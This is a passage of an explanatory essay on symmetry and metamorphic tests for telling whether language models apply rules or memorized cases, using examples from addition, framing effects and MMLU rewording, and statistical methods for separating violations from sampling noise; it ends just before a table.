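# Symmetry tests for telling a learned rule from a table of memorized cases

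## Case tables, rules and the symmetries that can tell them apart

A symmetry test is a way to find out how a language model, or any other system that answers questions, arrives at its answers. The tester changes a question in a way that should leave the right answer the same, or change it in a known way, and compares the two replies. Suppose a model answers 47 + 38 with 85 and 38 + 47 with 75. The order of the numbers does not affect the sum, and it barely affects the column method taught at school, which adds the same digits in each column either way. A model that used this method reliably would not give both answers. One guess is that the training text contained "47 + 38 = 85" and seldom or never contained the reverse, so the model recalled the first sum instead of working it out.

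The guess may well be wrong. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get two different answers, and a tester has to measure how often this happens (the noise floor) before drawing conclusions from a single pair. Even if the difference persists over many repetitions, several mechanisms could cause it, and they have different consequences for sums that nobody has tried yet.

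### Between a table and a rule

A case table stores particular inputs with their answers, and a system looks them up by exact match or by similarity. A rule is a procedure that computes the answer from the parts of the input and applies to every valid input. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve models on sums of two integers, defines a rule in much the same way.

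The computer scientist Hector Levesque illustrates the contrast with a thought experiment in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and must send out their sums. Book A is a pure case table. The first number picks the chapter, the second picks the section, and so on down twenty levels, where the sum is printed. Book B has a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque holds that the reader of Book A only looks things up, while anyone who memorizes Book B has learned to add.

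Book B also contains a table, so finding memorized facts in a system doesn't show whether it follows a rule. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, call such facts "unit rules". Adding 42 + 57 by columns, for example, requires having memorized 2 + 7 and 4 + 5. They count a system as following a rule when the unit rules it needs are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can cover them. Levesque looks at whether the method extends, not at the size of the inner table. Someone with a 100 × 100 table of two-digit sums and a procedure to go with it is still adding, but in base 100, and in binary a 2 × 2 table is enough. Book B needs perhaps one more page to handle lists and numbers of any length, while Book A cannot be extended at all.

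Most of what a language model might be doing lies between the two books. For example, its success on a question could depend on having trained on similar ones, even though it doesn't search a database. This is roughly what Hu and colleagues mean by "case-based reasoning". On a square grid of all two-digit sums, with the first number along one side and the second along the other, 47 + 38 has neighbors such as 47 + 37 and 46 + 38. Its mirror image, 38 + 47, lies across the diagonal among different neighbors. If the training data included many sums from one region and few from the other, the model could easily get one sum right and its mirror image wrong.

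The model could also hold many small tables, each for a part of the input. A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, describes "lookup table" features of this sort. One becomes active when the two inputs end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. A table of last digits needs only a hundred cells and works for sums of any length. If other parts of the network handle the carries, the tables and those parts together may amount to a rule.

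Adding long numbers in pieces fails on some sums if nothing handles the carries. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) describe a shortcut for addition that memorizes every two-digit sum and cuts longer numbers into two-digit pieces. This works on 1247 + 1338, where 12 + 13 is 25, 47 + 38 is 85, and the answer is 2585. On 1267 + 1358, the right-hand pieces add to 125, but the method drops the extra hundred and gives 2525 instead of 2625. The right-hand pieces overflow in 4,950 of their 10,000 possible combinations, so on four-digit sums the method gets about half the answers right, and most of the individual digits. Such a method is a heuristic, a partial regularity that gives the right answer on some range of inputs and not on others.

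A model can also combine enough heuristics to handle nearly every case. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined several open models, chiefly Llama3-8B, and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor a memory of past sums. One neuron becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to a range or a pattern in the input numbers. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little weight to 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. The effect of swapping the numbers in an addition would depend on which heuristics the model uses. Changing 47 + 38 to 38 + 47 would not affect a neuron that responds to the size of the result, but it would affect one that responds to the size of the first number.

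Finally, a model may have a general rule but execute it badly. It may sometimes drop a carry, or read the second number less reliably than the first. Such a positional bias could make it fail on 38 + 47 every time, for reasons unrelated to stored sums.

### Why no model stores every sum

For large numbers, counting rules out a complete table. Yan and colleagues draw both numbers from the integers below 2^64, which gives 2^128 possible sums, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Llama3-70B, one of the models in their study, has about 70 billion parameters, so each parameter would have to hold about 5 × 10^27 sums, or half that if 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 shared an entry. A partial table does not help much either. If a model had stored a trillion of these sums, the chance that a randomly drawn one would be among them is about 3 in 10^27.

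So when a model does well on random sums of this size, any tables it uses must be over parts (digits, pairs of digits, ranges). This rules out Book A but doesn't establish Book B, because the model could still be using heuristics or small tables without proper carrying.

This argument also fails for small numbers. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and any modern language model can store all of them, so a complete table is still a possible explanation in the example of 47 and 38. People also tend to ask about familiar cases rather than random ones, so a table of familiar cases can answer many of their questions.

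The number of entries a table would need matters because no symmetry test could detect a complete and correct table. The right answers respect every symmetry of the task, so a table of right answers does too. The philosopher Ned Block raised the general form of this worry in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, while the processing inside makes one intelligent and the other not. His best-known case is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Levesque replies that Book A would need 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe, and that a book that cannot exist shows nothing about real systems. Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), makes the same reply in defense of the Turing test, which compares a computer's conversation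 with a person's. The reply seems right for real models, but it doesn't refute Block's point of principle, and in domains small enough to store, a complete table could still pass the tests in practice.

### The formal statement

Write x for a question and f(x) for its correct answer. Let g be a transformation, meaning a specified change to the question, and let g′ be the matching change to the answer. Then g is a symmetry of the task if, for every valid x,

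f(gx) = g′f(x).

The equation means that changing the question and then answering it gives the same result as answering it and then changing the answer. It holds for the task, and the test is whether it also holds for the model. If M(x) is the model's answer to x, a violation is a pair of questions x and gx for which M(gx) differs from g′M(x).

For a swap, x is 47 + 38, gx is 38 + 47, and g′ leaves the answer unchanged at 85. Subtraction also has a swap, but its g′ must reverse the sign, since 47 − 38 is 9 and 38 − 47 is −9.

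A relabeling replaces the symbols one for one and keeps the structure of the problem. Let d stand for 4, k for 7, p for 3, m for 8 and t for 5. The question 47 + 38 becomes dk + pm, and g′ rewrites the old answer in the new symbols, turning 85 into mt. Given the key, the column method works as well on these letters as on digits. The relabeling comes after training, which matters because all characters are equally meaningless to an untrained network. Zaremba and Sutskever point out that scrambling the characters, with "a" for "q" and so on throughout, has no effect on their network's ability to learn the task. A trained model, however, has seen many examples that use 7 and none that use k in that role.

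A reframing describes the same facts in other words or from another point of view. "Ann has 47 stamps and buys 38 more; how many has she now?" should get 85 again. Sometimes g′ changes the answer, as when a sum becomes a question about the calendar. *A geometric calculator*, an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B by the interpretability company Goodfire, traces how the model finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 back to February. Here g turns the bare sum into the calendar question, g′ turns 14 into February, and the model uses the same machinery for adding in both. Ideally, a model that passes a reframing test does so through shared machinery like this, but its answers alone can't show whether it does.

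### What accuracy leaves open

A high score on addition problems does not show how a model adds, because every hypothesis on the list predicts a high score when the test questions resemble the training questions. Zaremba and Sutskever trained a small network to add two nine-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy (scoring each digit with the correct earlier digits supplied), but wrote that they did not know how heavily it relied on memorization, because their training and test questions came from the same distribution. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models to a perfect score on randomly chosen held-out problems and still classified them as case-based. A random split leaves almost every test question surrounded by close neighbors in the training set, so lookup by similarity can do very well on it. Harder benchmarks have the same problem. Yan and colleagues observe that a multi-step word problem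 hides most of its steps, and a correct final answer does not show which of them came from a rule.

A symmetry can distinguish a rule from a table when accuracy cannot, because it links questions that a table stores separately. Nothing in a table makes the entry for 47 + 38 agree with the entry for 38 + 47. Suppose two adders are each right on 98 percent of sums. The first is a table with corrupted entries scattered independently through it. The second follows a procedure that omits a certain kind of carry, so when it is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer whichever number comes first. If a tester asks every sum in both orders, the first adder gives conflicting answers on nearly 4 percent of the pairs (1 − 0.98² is 0.0396), and the second on none.

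Real tables need not be so obliging. Training text may contain both orders equally often, in which case their errors will tend to go together. Or the table may have the symmetry built into its index. Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues, in *Storage and retrieval of addition facts*, propose that people remember single-digit sums by the larger and the smaller number, so that 4 + 2 and 2 + 4 lead to the same stored fact. A memory organized like that passes every swap test without calculating anything. The two-digit shortcut that loses the hundred passes as well, since 1358 + 1267 comes out at 2525 just as 1267 + 1358 does. Each symmetry exposes only the mechanisms that treat its linked questions differently, and this is the main reason for testing with more than one. (The philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that no finite run of answers settles which rule someone is following sets a further limit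 on what agreement can establish.)

As the last example shows, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. If a model gives 85 for a sum in one order and 75 in the other, at least one answer is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it can't detect an error when both answers are wrong in the same way. Not needing an answer key helps only a little with addition, where keys are easy to make, but it makes testing possible for moral judgments or preferences, where people disagree about the key or there is none.

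### Two origins

The idea has one root in the philosophy of mind and another in software engineering. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used it to argue about the structure of thought. They start from the observation that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. This would be a strange coincidence if people learned a language as a tourist learns a phrase book, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. It is what we would expect if people build sentences, and the thoughts behind them, out of reusable parts. Swapping the names changes the meaning, so here g exchanges the names and g′ exchanges the lover and the beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that vocabulary is like a phrase book, since a person can know "cat" without knowing what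 "deciduous conifer" means. That fits the picture of a rule as a procedure working over small tables.

They concluded from systematicity that the mind, at the level of thought, cannot be a network of the kind connectionists were then proposing. Their critics have disputed both this conclusion and how systematic human thinking really is. We can use a symmetry test without settling either dispute. The test uses the same contrast between the phrase book and the grammar, but it measures how systematic a given system is instead of assuming that it is systematic.

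Software engineers arrived at the same comparison because testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed deriving new tests from a test that the program has apparently passed. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues, in a survey of the field that grew out of that report, illustrate the method with the sine function. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester can run a program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the outputs without knowing the correct value of either.

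Chen and colleagues give an example in which both kinds of g′ appear, a program that solves a system of linear equations. Swapping two of the equations should leave the solution unchanged, while swapping two columns of coefficients should swap the corresponding two entries of the solution. Another of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The result is hard to check in a large network, but the tester can ask for the route back and expect the same distance. The two distances can differ if some links run only one way, as in a city with one-way streets, and a tester who overlooked that would mistake the difference for a fault in the program.

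## Choosing a transformation that the intended solution must respect

The tester who overlooked the one-way streets assumed a symmetry that the task did not have. A tester can catch most such mistakes before asking the model anything.

### Five checks, in order

The first step is to write down the intended solution and see which changes to the question don't affect its answer. For example, swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged in column addition but not in subtraction.

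Choosing a transformation also means deciding whether the answer should change, which is easy to get wrong when one score covers several tasks. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined faults in their own tests of safety benchmarks. Their score divided how much a model reacted to edits of substance by how much it reacted to edits of format or wording. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, an edit of substance should reverse the answer, so a competent model gets a high ratio. On BBQ, which tests for social bias, a fair model should not react to such an edit, so its fairness lowers the ratio.

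The next step is to check that the transformation leaves everything relevant unchanged. *perturber* (2026), a paper on software for rewording test questions, changes only the question and keeps the answer options and the key byte-for-byte identical. It is also worth checking that the change reached the model. One of Li and colleagues' edits was supposed to relabel the answer options, but it wrote to a field that the scoring program never read, so on two benchmarks every question reached the model unchanged. A tester who missed this would have found no violations and called the model consistent.

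The next step is to work out what each hypothesis predicts. Swapping the two numbers can't distinguish the column method from a table that already holds both orders, because neither predicts violations. It also can't distinguish a table that holds only one order from a rule-follower that misreads the second number, because both predict violations.

Training can also remove violations. In *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) trained models on varied phrasings of the same problems, which improved their performance across such variations. If training covered both phrasings in a test, a pass gives little evidence about phrasings it did not cover. This is a reason to prefer transformations with many versions. A sum of two numbers has only two orders, but there are about 19 trillion ways to give each of the ten digits its own letter of the alphabet, and no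 training set includes sums in more than a small fraction of those codes.

The changed question should also be no harder in itself than the original. Replacing digits with letters fails this check unless the tester adds a control, because the model has to decode the letters or calculate in an unfamiliar notation. The letters also put rare tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) where the model usually sees common ones. Either problem could cause errors in a model that has learned a good rule for addition, which is the main difficulty with the digit-to-symbol test of arithmetic.

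Rewording a question can make it easier or harder, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), rewriting questions raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on average. *RePro* (2026) used proofs to verify rewritten mathematics problems and their answers, but the small model Qwen2-1.5B still lost 21 points on the easiest level. Some other models gained, often because the new version stated the conditions more clearly. So a proof that two questions have the same answer doesn't show that they are equally hard.

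One partial check is whether overall accuracy changes. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) put statistics questions to 26 models, 30 times in the original form and 30 times with added context, and the differences in the number of correct answers centered near zero. This check would detect an edit that usually helps or usually hurts, but not one that helps on some questions and hurts on others, as its authors acknowledge. In *perturber*, one type of edit left every model's accuracy almost unchanged while altering about fifty of each model's answers.

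A final check is to have people read a sample of the pairs, especially when a language model wrote them. For *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), a language model was meant to paraphrase explanations without changing their meaning. Human readers accepted 36 of 50 paraphrases on a strict standard and 43 on a lenient one. If 14 of 50 paraphrases are faulty, they alone could produce a violation rate of up to 28 percent. The readers should not know how the model answered, or they may look harder for faults in the pairs it failed. For *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two authors reviewed 690 test items blind in this way and approved 462. Their reasons for rejecting items included paraphrases that changed the answer, ambiguous questions, and wrong answer keys.

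### Reordering, relabeling and reframing

Reordering is sound when the intended solution treats the parts as an unordered collection, like the numbers in a sum or the premises of a deduction. It can change the correct answer even where it looks safe. In 3 + 4 × 5, swapping the numbers on either side of the plus sign gives 4 + 3 × 5, which lowers the answer from 23 to 19 because the 4 was being multiplied by 5. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question is normally fine unless one of them reads "both A and B". In a story, the order of the sentences often gives the order of events. "She took the pill and fell ill" suggests that the pill made her ill, while "she fell ill and took the pill" suggests that she took it as treatment.

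Relabeling is sound when the solution uses only the structure of the problem. "Every dog is an animal; Rex is a dog; is Rex an animal?" can become "Every blick is a dorp; Rex is a blick; is Rex a dorp?" The deduction is the same, but the model can no longer answer from memorized facts about dogs. Relabeling is not sound for "Ann and Tom have a baby. Which of them gave birth?" because the names are the evidence, and the question has no answer if we call the parents P and Q. A relabeling also has to be one-to-one. If 4 and 7 both become d in an addition problem, then 47 and 74 both become dd, and nobody can recover the sum.

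Reframing is the hardest transformation to get right. "Ann gives Ben 3 of her 10 apples" and "Ben gets 3 of Ann's 10 apples" are interchangeable if the question is how many Ann has left. "75% lean" and "25% fat" also imply each other, but people rate ground beef more favorably when they read "75% lean". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two explanations. The traditional one is that "lean" has more pleasant associations, which bias the judgment. The other is that a speaker who says "75% lean" implies that ground beef is usually less lean than that, and the listener reasonably takes this into account. If the second explanation is right, this reframing changes the evidence, and it is unsound for the same reason as renaming Ann and Tom. Changing the narrator in a moral dilemma might also change the evidence.

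### Can a changed answer be reasonable?

The best-known reframing is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose program A. Another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under program A, 400 people would die, while program B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose program A.

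In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman make "invariance" an essential condition of rational choice. Two descriptions that the chooser, on reflection, would recognize as the same problem should lead to the same choice. They compare a failure of invariance to looking at two mountains and finding that one seems taller from one spot and the other seems taller from another. Something is wrong with our perception, because the mountains haven't moved. Tversky and Kahneman rank invariance above transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They think one could question transitivity.

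The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie reply that this leaves "the same problem" underspecified. Two statements are logically equivalent if each implies the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, ask for more, namely that a listener can draw no inference relevant to the choice from the fact that the speaker picked one wording over the other. They call this information equivalence. Write K for some background fact that matters to the listener, such as "this treatment works better than most", and w₁ and w₂ for the two wordings a speaker might use. If speakers use w₁ more often when K is true, so that

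P(w₁ | K) > P(w₁ | not K),

then by Bayes' theorem

P(K | w₁) > P(K | w₂).

A listener who hears w₁ then has more reason to believe K than one who hears w₂, even though the two wordings are logically equivalent.

*Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment that puts numbers on this. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white came up three times each, 83 percent of those with one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36 percent of those with five. Suppose a listener doesn't know which die the speaker rolled and considers the two equally likely. On hearing "black three out of six times", the listener should put the chance that the die has one black side at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 percent. If the speaker describes the same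 rolls in terms of white, the chance is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21 percent.

Listeners pick up such hints. In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one, and were asked to pour water from the full glass into the empty one and then hand over "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". They handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup.

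The reply is convincing for single proportions like the fat in beef, but much less so for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie wrote that they did not know whether leakage was important there, and McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, still call its relevance "not well-established". Both options come in the same frame, so the word "saved" would have to hint that the certain option in particular was the better one. A preliminary experiment gives some suggestive evidence for this, since 81 percent of people who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, against 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But these participants could frame each option separately, and most described one outcome of the gamble as lives saved and the other as deaths.

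Other critics have blamed the wording. "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, and it leaves out what happens to the other 400. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, added the word "exactly" and still found a strong effect. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, report that the effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which outcomes the descriptions mention. But *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, a replication with 1,697 participants, found that some of the effect remains when both versions mention every outcome. So mismatched descriptions seem to explain only part of the shift.

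McKenzie and colleagues have another defense, which doesn't depend on hints. Someone may have no settled preference between 200 certain survivors and the gamble. If neither option is better by that person's own values, choosing one under one description and the other under another is not a mistake. Kahneman suggested letting the choosers decide whether the difference in wording matters, but people disagree about this too. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Frisch (1993) of people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the frame. In one experiment, 69 percent of them said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same, and in another only 47 percent did.

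Testers of language models should take the reply seriously, whoever is right about human rationality. Models learn from human writing, where a speaker's choice of words carries information, and a model could well have learned to use it. If a model rates the beef differently when "75% lean" becomes "25% fat", it may be applying a general rule about what speakers imply, so the change would not be evidence of a table of memorized cases.

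The tester can reduce the problem by giving both figures in both versions and varying only their order, or by saying in the question that a coin toss decided the wording. Experimenters assign frames at random, which makes them uninformative, but a participant who doesn't know this may still take the wording as a hint.

It also helps to use choices in which one answer is worse by any standard. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000 and, at the same time, between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is better whether the person wins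 or loses. When another group saw the two combinations already added up, everyone chose the better one. It is hard to see how a hint from the speaker or an unsettled preference could justify the worse choice.

### Lost familiarity or added difficulty

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used rewording to look for memorized test questions. They took 100 questions in six subjects from MMLU, a public multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a paraphrase, and the other used indirect reference, describing the key people or things instead of naming them. Six models answered all three versions, with the following percentages correct.

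| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Indirect wording adds a step, so a model that purely reasoned could still do worse on it than on the original wording. Suppose "When did Napoleon become emperor?" becomes "When did the emperor who lost at Waterloo take the title?" Someone who knows the date but not who lost at Waterloo will now fail, without having memorized the original question. Reddy M and Karmakar write that a model that purely reasoned would show no drop, and they attribute the average drop of 7 points to models' reliance on familiar phrasing, but the added step could also contribute to it.

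The added step can't explain the whole drop either. Scores already fall by 5 of the 7 points on plain paraphrases, which don't have that step, and two of the models did better on the indirect versions than on the paraphrases. But the paraphrases could be harder for other reasons, such as vagueness or mistakes, and the study reports no human check of them. GPT-4o, which wrote the indirect versions, was the only model that lost nothing on them, and it gained 9 points on its own paraphrases.

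The pattern across subjects doesn't show whether the drops came from memorization or from careless rewording. The largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in law and in a set of moral scenarios. Reddy M and Karmakar connect this with a web search for copies of MMLU questions, but that search found the most copies in science and mathematics. They also left the questions they had searched for out of the rewording test, so we can't tell whether the drops were concentrated in copied questions. Legal questions often depend on an exact term, so careless rewording could do more damage there than in history, where the drop was only 2.1 points.

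Some of the scores look doubtful. DeepSeek-R1's 29 percent on the original questions is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to a special form of memorization, but a fault in extracting the model's answers seems more likely to me than a strong reasoning model being unable to do much better than guessing. In tests by Li and colleagues, a program could extract an answer from only 44 percent of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong. The breakdown by subject also gives a different average for the original questions, 66.0 percent, which would make the drop 11.5 points.

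The control that would separate the two explanations is a set of new questions, written after the models' training ended and matched to the old ones in subject and difficulty. The tester would reword these by the same procedure. No model can have memorized the new originals, so any drop on them must come from added difficulty or bad rewriting, and the extra drop on the old questions estimates the effect of lost familiarity:

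lost familiarity ≈ drop on old questions − drop on new questions.

If the new questions also lost 7 points, the drop on MMLU would be no evidence of memorization. If they lost 2, about 5 points of the MMLU drop could be due to familiarity. Reddy M and Karmakar propose writing new questions and trying them out on people first, but they would use them to measure accuracy directly. As a control, the new questions would need to be asked in both wordings.

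*CleanScore* (2026) checks its rewrites without needing new questions. A rewrite that is harder than its original, or that drops needed information, should make several models fail at once. The check therefore counts the questions that at least two models got right in the public version but wrong in each of two rewrites, and compares that count with the number expected by chance. A count near chance is fairly good evidence that the rewrites are sound. A high count is harder to interpret, because models trained on the same public text may have memorized the same questions and would also fail together on the rewrites.

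## Counting violations and separating them from noise

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 sums in both orders, and in 180 pairs exactly one of the two answers is right. The model has violated the symmetry of addition 180 times, but the order of the numbers may not be the cause. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and makes its errors at random, it would produce about 180 such pairs even if the tester asked each sum twice in the same order.

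### What to count

A tester can count mismatches, meaning pairs whose answers differ when they should agree, or count pairs with exactly one right answer. The two counts differ only when some pairs have two different wrong answers. If a model outputs 75 for 47 + 38 and 95 for 38 + 47, the pair is a mismatch with no right answer, so only the first count includes it. If the model outputs 75 both times, neither count includes the pair. On yes-or-no questions the counts are always equal, because two wrong answers have to be the same.

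Counting the pairs whose two answers differ follows the definition of a violation and needs no answer key. Counting the pairs in which exactly one answer is right needs a key, but this count is easier to predict from a model's accuracy. Yan and colleagues use the second method for their swapped sums.

In multiple-choice tests, the tester has to compare the text of the chosen options, not their letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that a model that answers A however the options are shuffled is choosing a different option each time. They also show why a low violation count doesn't indicate accuracy. When they combined a model's probabilities for one ordering with those for the reverse ordering, the answers to about 16 percent of the questions stopped changing, but about two in five of those answers were wrong.

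### How many violations slips would produce

Call an error a slip if it happens at random, so that the model might well get the same question right on another try. Suppose the model is right with probability p in each order, and its slips in the two orders are independent. The chance that it is right in the first order and wrong in the second is p(1 − p). The chance of the reverse is the same, so the chance that exactly one answer is right is

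2p(1 − p).

At 90 percent accuracy, 1,000 pairs should include 810 with two right answers, 90 that are right only in the first order, 90 that are right only in the second, and 10 with two wrong answers. That makes 180 pairs with one right answer and a total of 180 to 190 mismatches, depending on how often the two wrong answers match. A tester who counts only the pairs that are right in the first order and wrong in the second should expect 90.

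The expected number of violations falls quickly as accuracy rises, to about 20 per 1,000 at 99 percent accuracy. A raw violation count therefore largely measures accuracy. Across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between a model's accuracy and the share of questions on which reordering the options changed its answer.

The formula also assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always gets 800 of the sums right and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, but only the 200 hard sums can produce violations, and half of them will, so slips account for 100 pairs instead of 180. In general, if p varies from question to question with mean p̄, the expected share is

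2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2 Var(p).

A tester who compared this model's 180 violations with the simple formula would conclude that nothing was wrong, even though 80 of them need another explanation.

The remedy is to stratify the sums by difficulty (for example, by number of digits and carries), work out the expected number of violations in each group from that group's accuracy, and add up the results. Sums within a group will still differ somewhat in difficulty, so the expected total will be a little too high and the tester may miss some real violations.

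### Asking the same pair many times

Repeated sampling gives a much sharper test. The tester asks each sum ten times in each order, with the model's usual randomness switched on, and looks for stable violations. The strictest kind is a pair with ten right answers in one order and ten wrong answers in the other. With a slip rate of 10 percent, the chance of this is

2 × 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹.

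If slips were independent, the chance of finding even one stable violation among 50,000 pairs would be about 3 in a million, so a few stable violations are enough to rule out independent slips as the whole explanation.

This test doesn't require stratifying. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the chance that noise produces a violation can't exceed 2 × (1/4)¹⁰, or about 2 in a million, even on questions the model gets right half the time. A looser threshold loses this advantage. If a violation means at least five right answers out of ten in one order and fewer than five in the other, a model that is right half the time in both orders will produce one on 47 percent of its pairs.

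Most pairs don't need twenty answers. A fully stable violation shows up as a mismatch on the first attempt, so the tester can ask every pair once and repeat only the mismatched ones. With 1,000 pairs and 180 mismatches, this takes 5,600 answers instead of 20,000. The calculation above still holds if the tester doesn't count the first answers among the ten. Each repeat should be a separate request, because the model may copy its earlier answer if that answer is in the context.

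Stable violations show that the model's chance of being right depends on the order, but not why.

### Repeats at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable one. Testers often use this setting to remove noise, but repeating a test case then adds no information, because the answer is the same each time.

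Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 55 percent in one order and 45 percent in the other, with the rest on a single wrong answer. With ordinary sampling, it will often be wrong in both orders, and the chance of ten right answers in the first order and ten wrong in the second is about 6 in a million. At temperature zero, it will be right every time in the first order and wrong every time in the second, which makes a small difference in probability look like a stable violation. For Llama3-8B, Yan and colleagues report 4,783 ten-out-of-ten violations at temperature zero and 1 at a temperature of 0.7.

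Ok and colleagues found direct evidence that close calls of this kind are common. They took each open model's most probable letter as its answer, which is equivalent to temperature zero for a one-letter reply. The answers that changed with the order of the options were mostly ones where the top two options had been close in probability. When a question whose answer changed was paired with one whose answer didn't, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its top two probabilities about 85 percent of the time.

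*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in terms of variance. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. This turns randomness in the model's answers, which repeats can average out, into differences between questions, which repeats can't reduce. When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends reading its probability directly, which would give the tester the 55 and 45 percent in the example above without any sampling.

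Answers at temperature zero still vary a little in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The number of requests a server handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers inside the network, and this changes the rounding. Fixing this order made all 1,000 replies identical. So the variation at temperature zero comes from rounding, and it greatly understates how often the model would make mistakes under ordinary sampling.

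### Measuring the noise floor

Measuring the noise floor, the rate at which a model gives different answers to identical prompts, avoids relying on the assumptions behind 2p(1 − p). In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) apply the same idea to people. They treat differences between a person's answers to the same choice within one block of trials as random error, which lets them separate careless answers from preferences that really are inconsistent. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people can't completely forget what they thought the last time, so models are easier to test this way.

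The tester asks the original question twice and the changed question twice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the model's chances of being right on the two versions. The chance that exactly one answer is right is p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) for one answer to each version. For two answers to the same version it is 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

(p₁ − p₂)².

The excess is zero when the change makes no difference to the model's accuracy, however hard the question is, so the method needs no stratifying. Because the effect is squared, the excess is small unless the effect is large. If swapping the numbers changes the model's accuracy on every sum by 20 percentage points, it adds only 4 points to the rate of disagreement.

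Measuring noise by repeating only the original version can mislead. Suppose the model is right 70 percent of the time on the original and 90 percent on the changed version. Two answers to the original disagree 42 percent of the time, while one answer to each version disagrees 34 percent of the time. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives −8 points, so the change seems to have made the model more consistent, but the result is negative only because the tester measured noise on the harder version. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of models that handle images as well as text, repeats only the original ordering and warns that the subtraction can come out negative.

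Ok and colleagues measured the noise floor of three closed models on MMLU questions. They asked every question in four orders and repeated one of them. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the answers differed.

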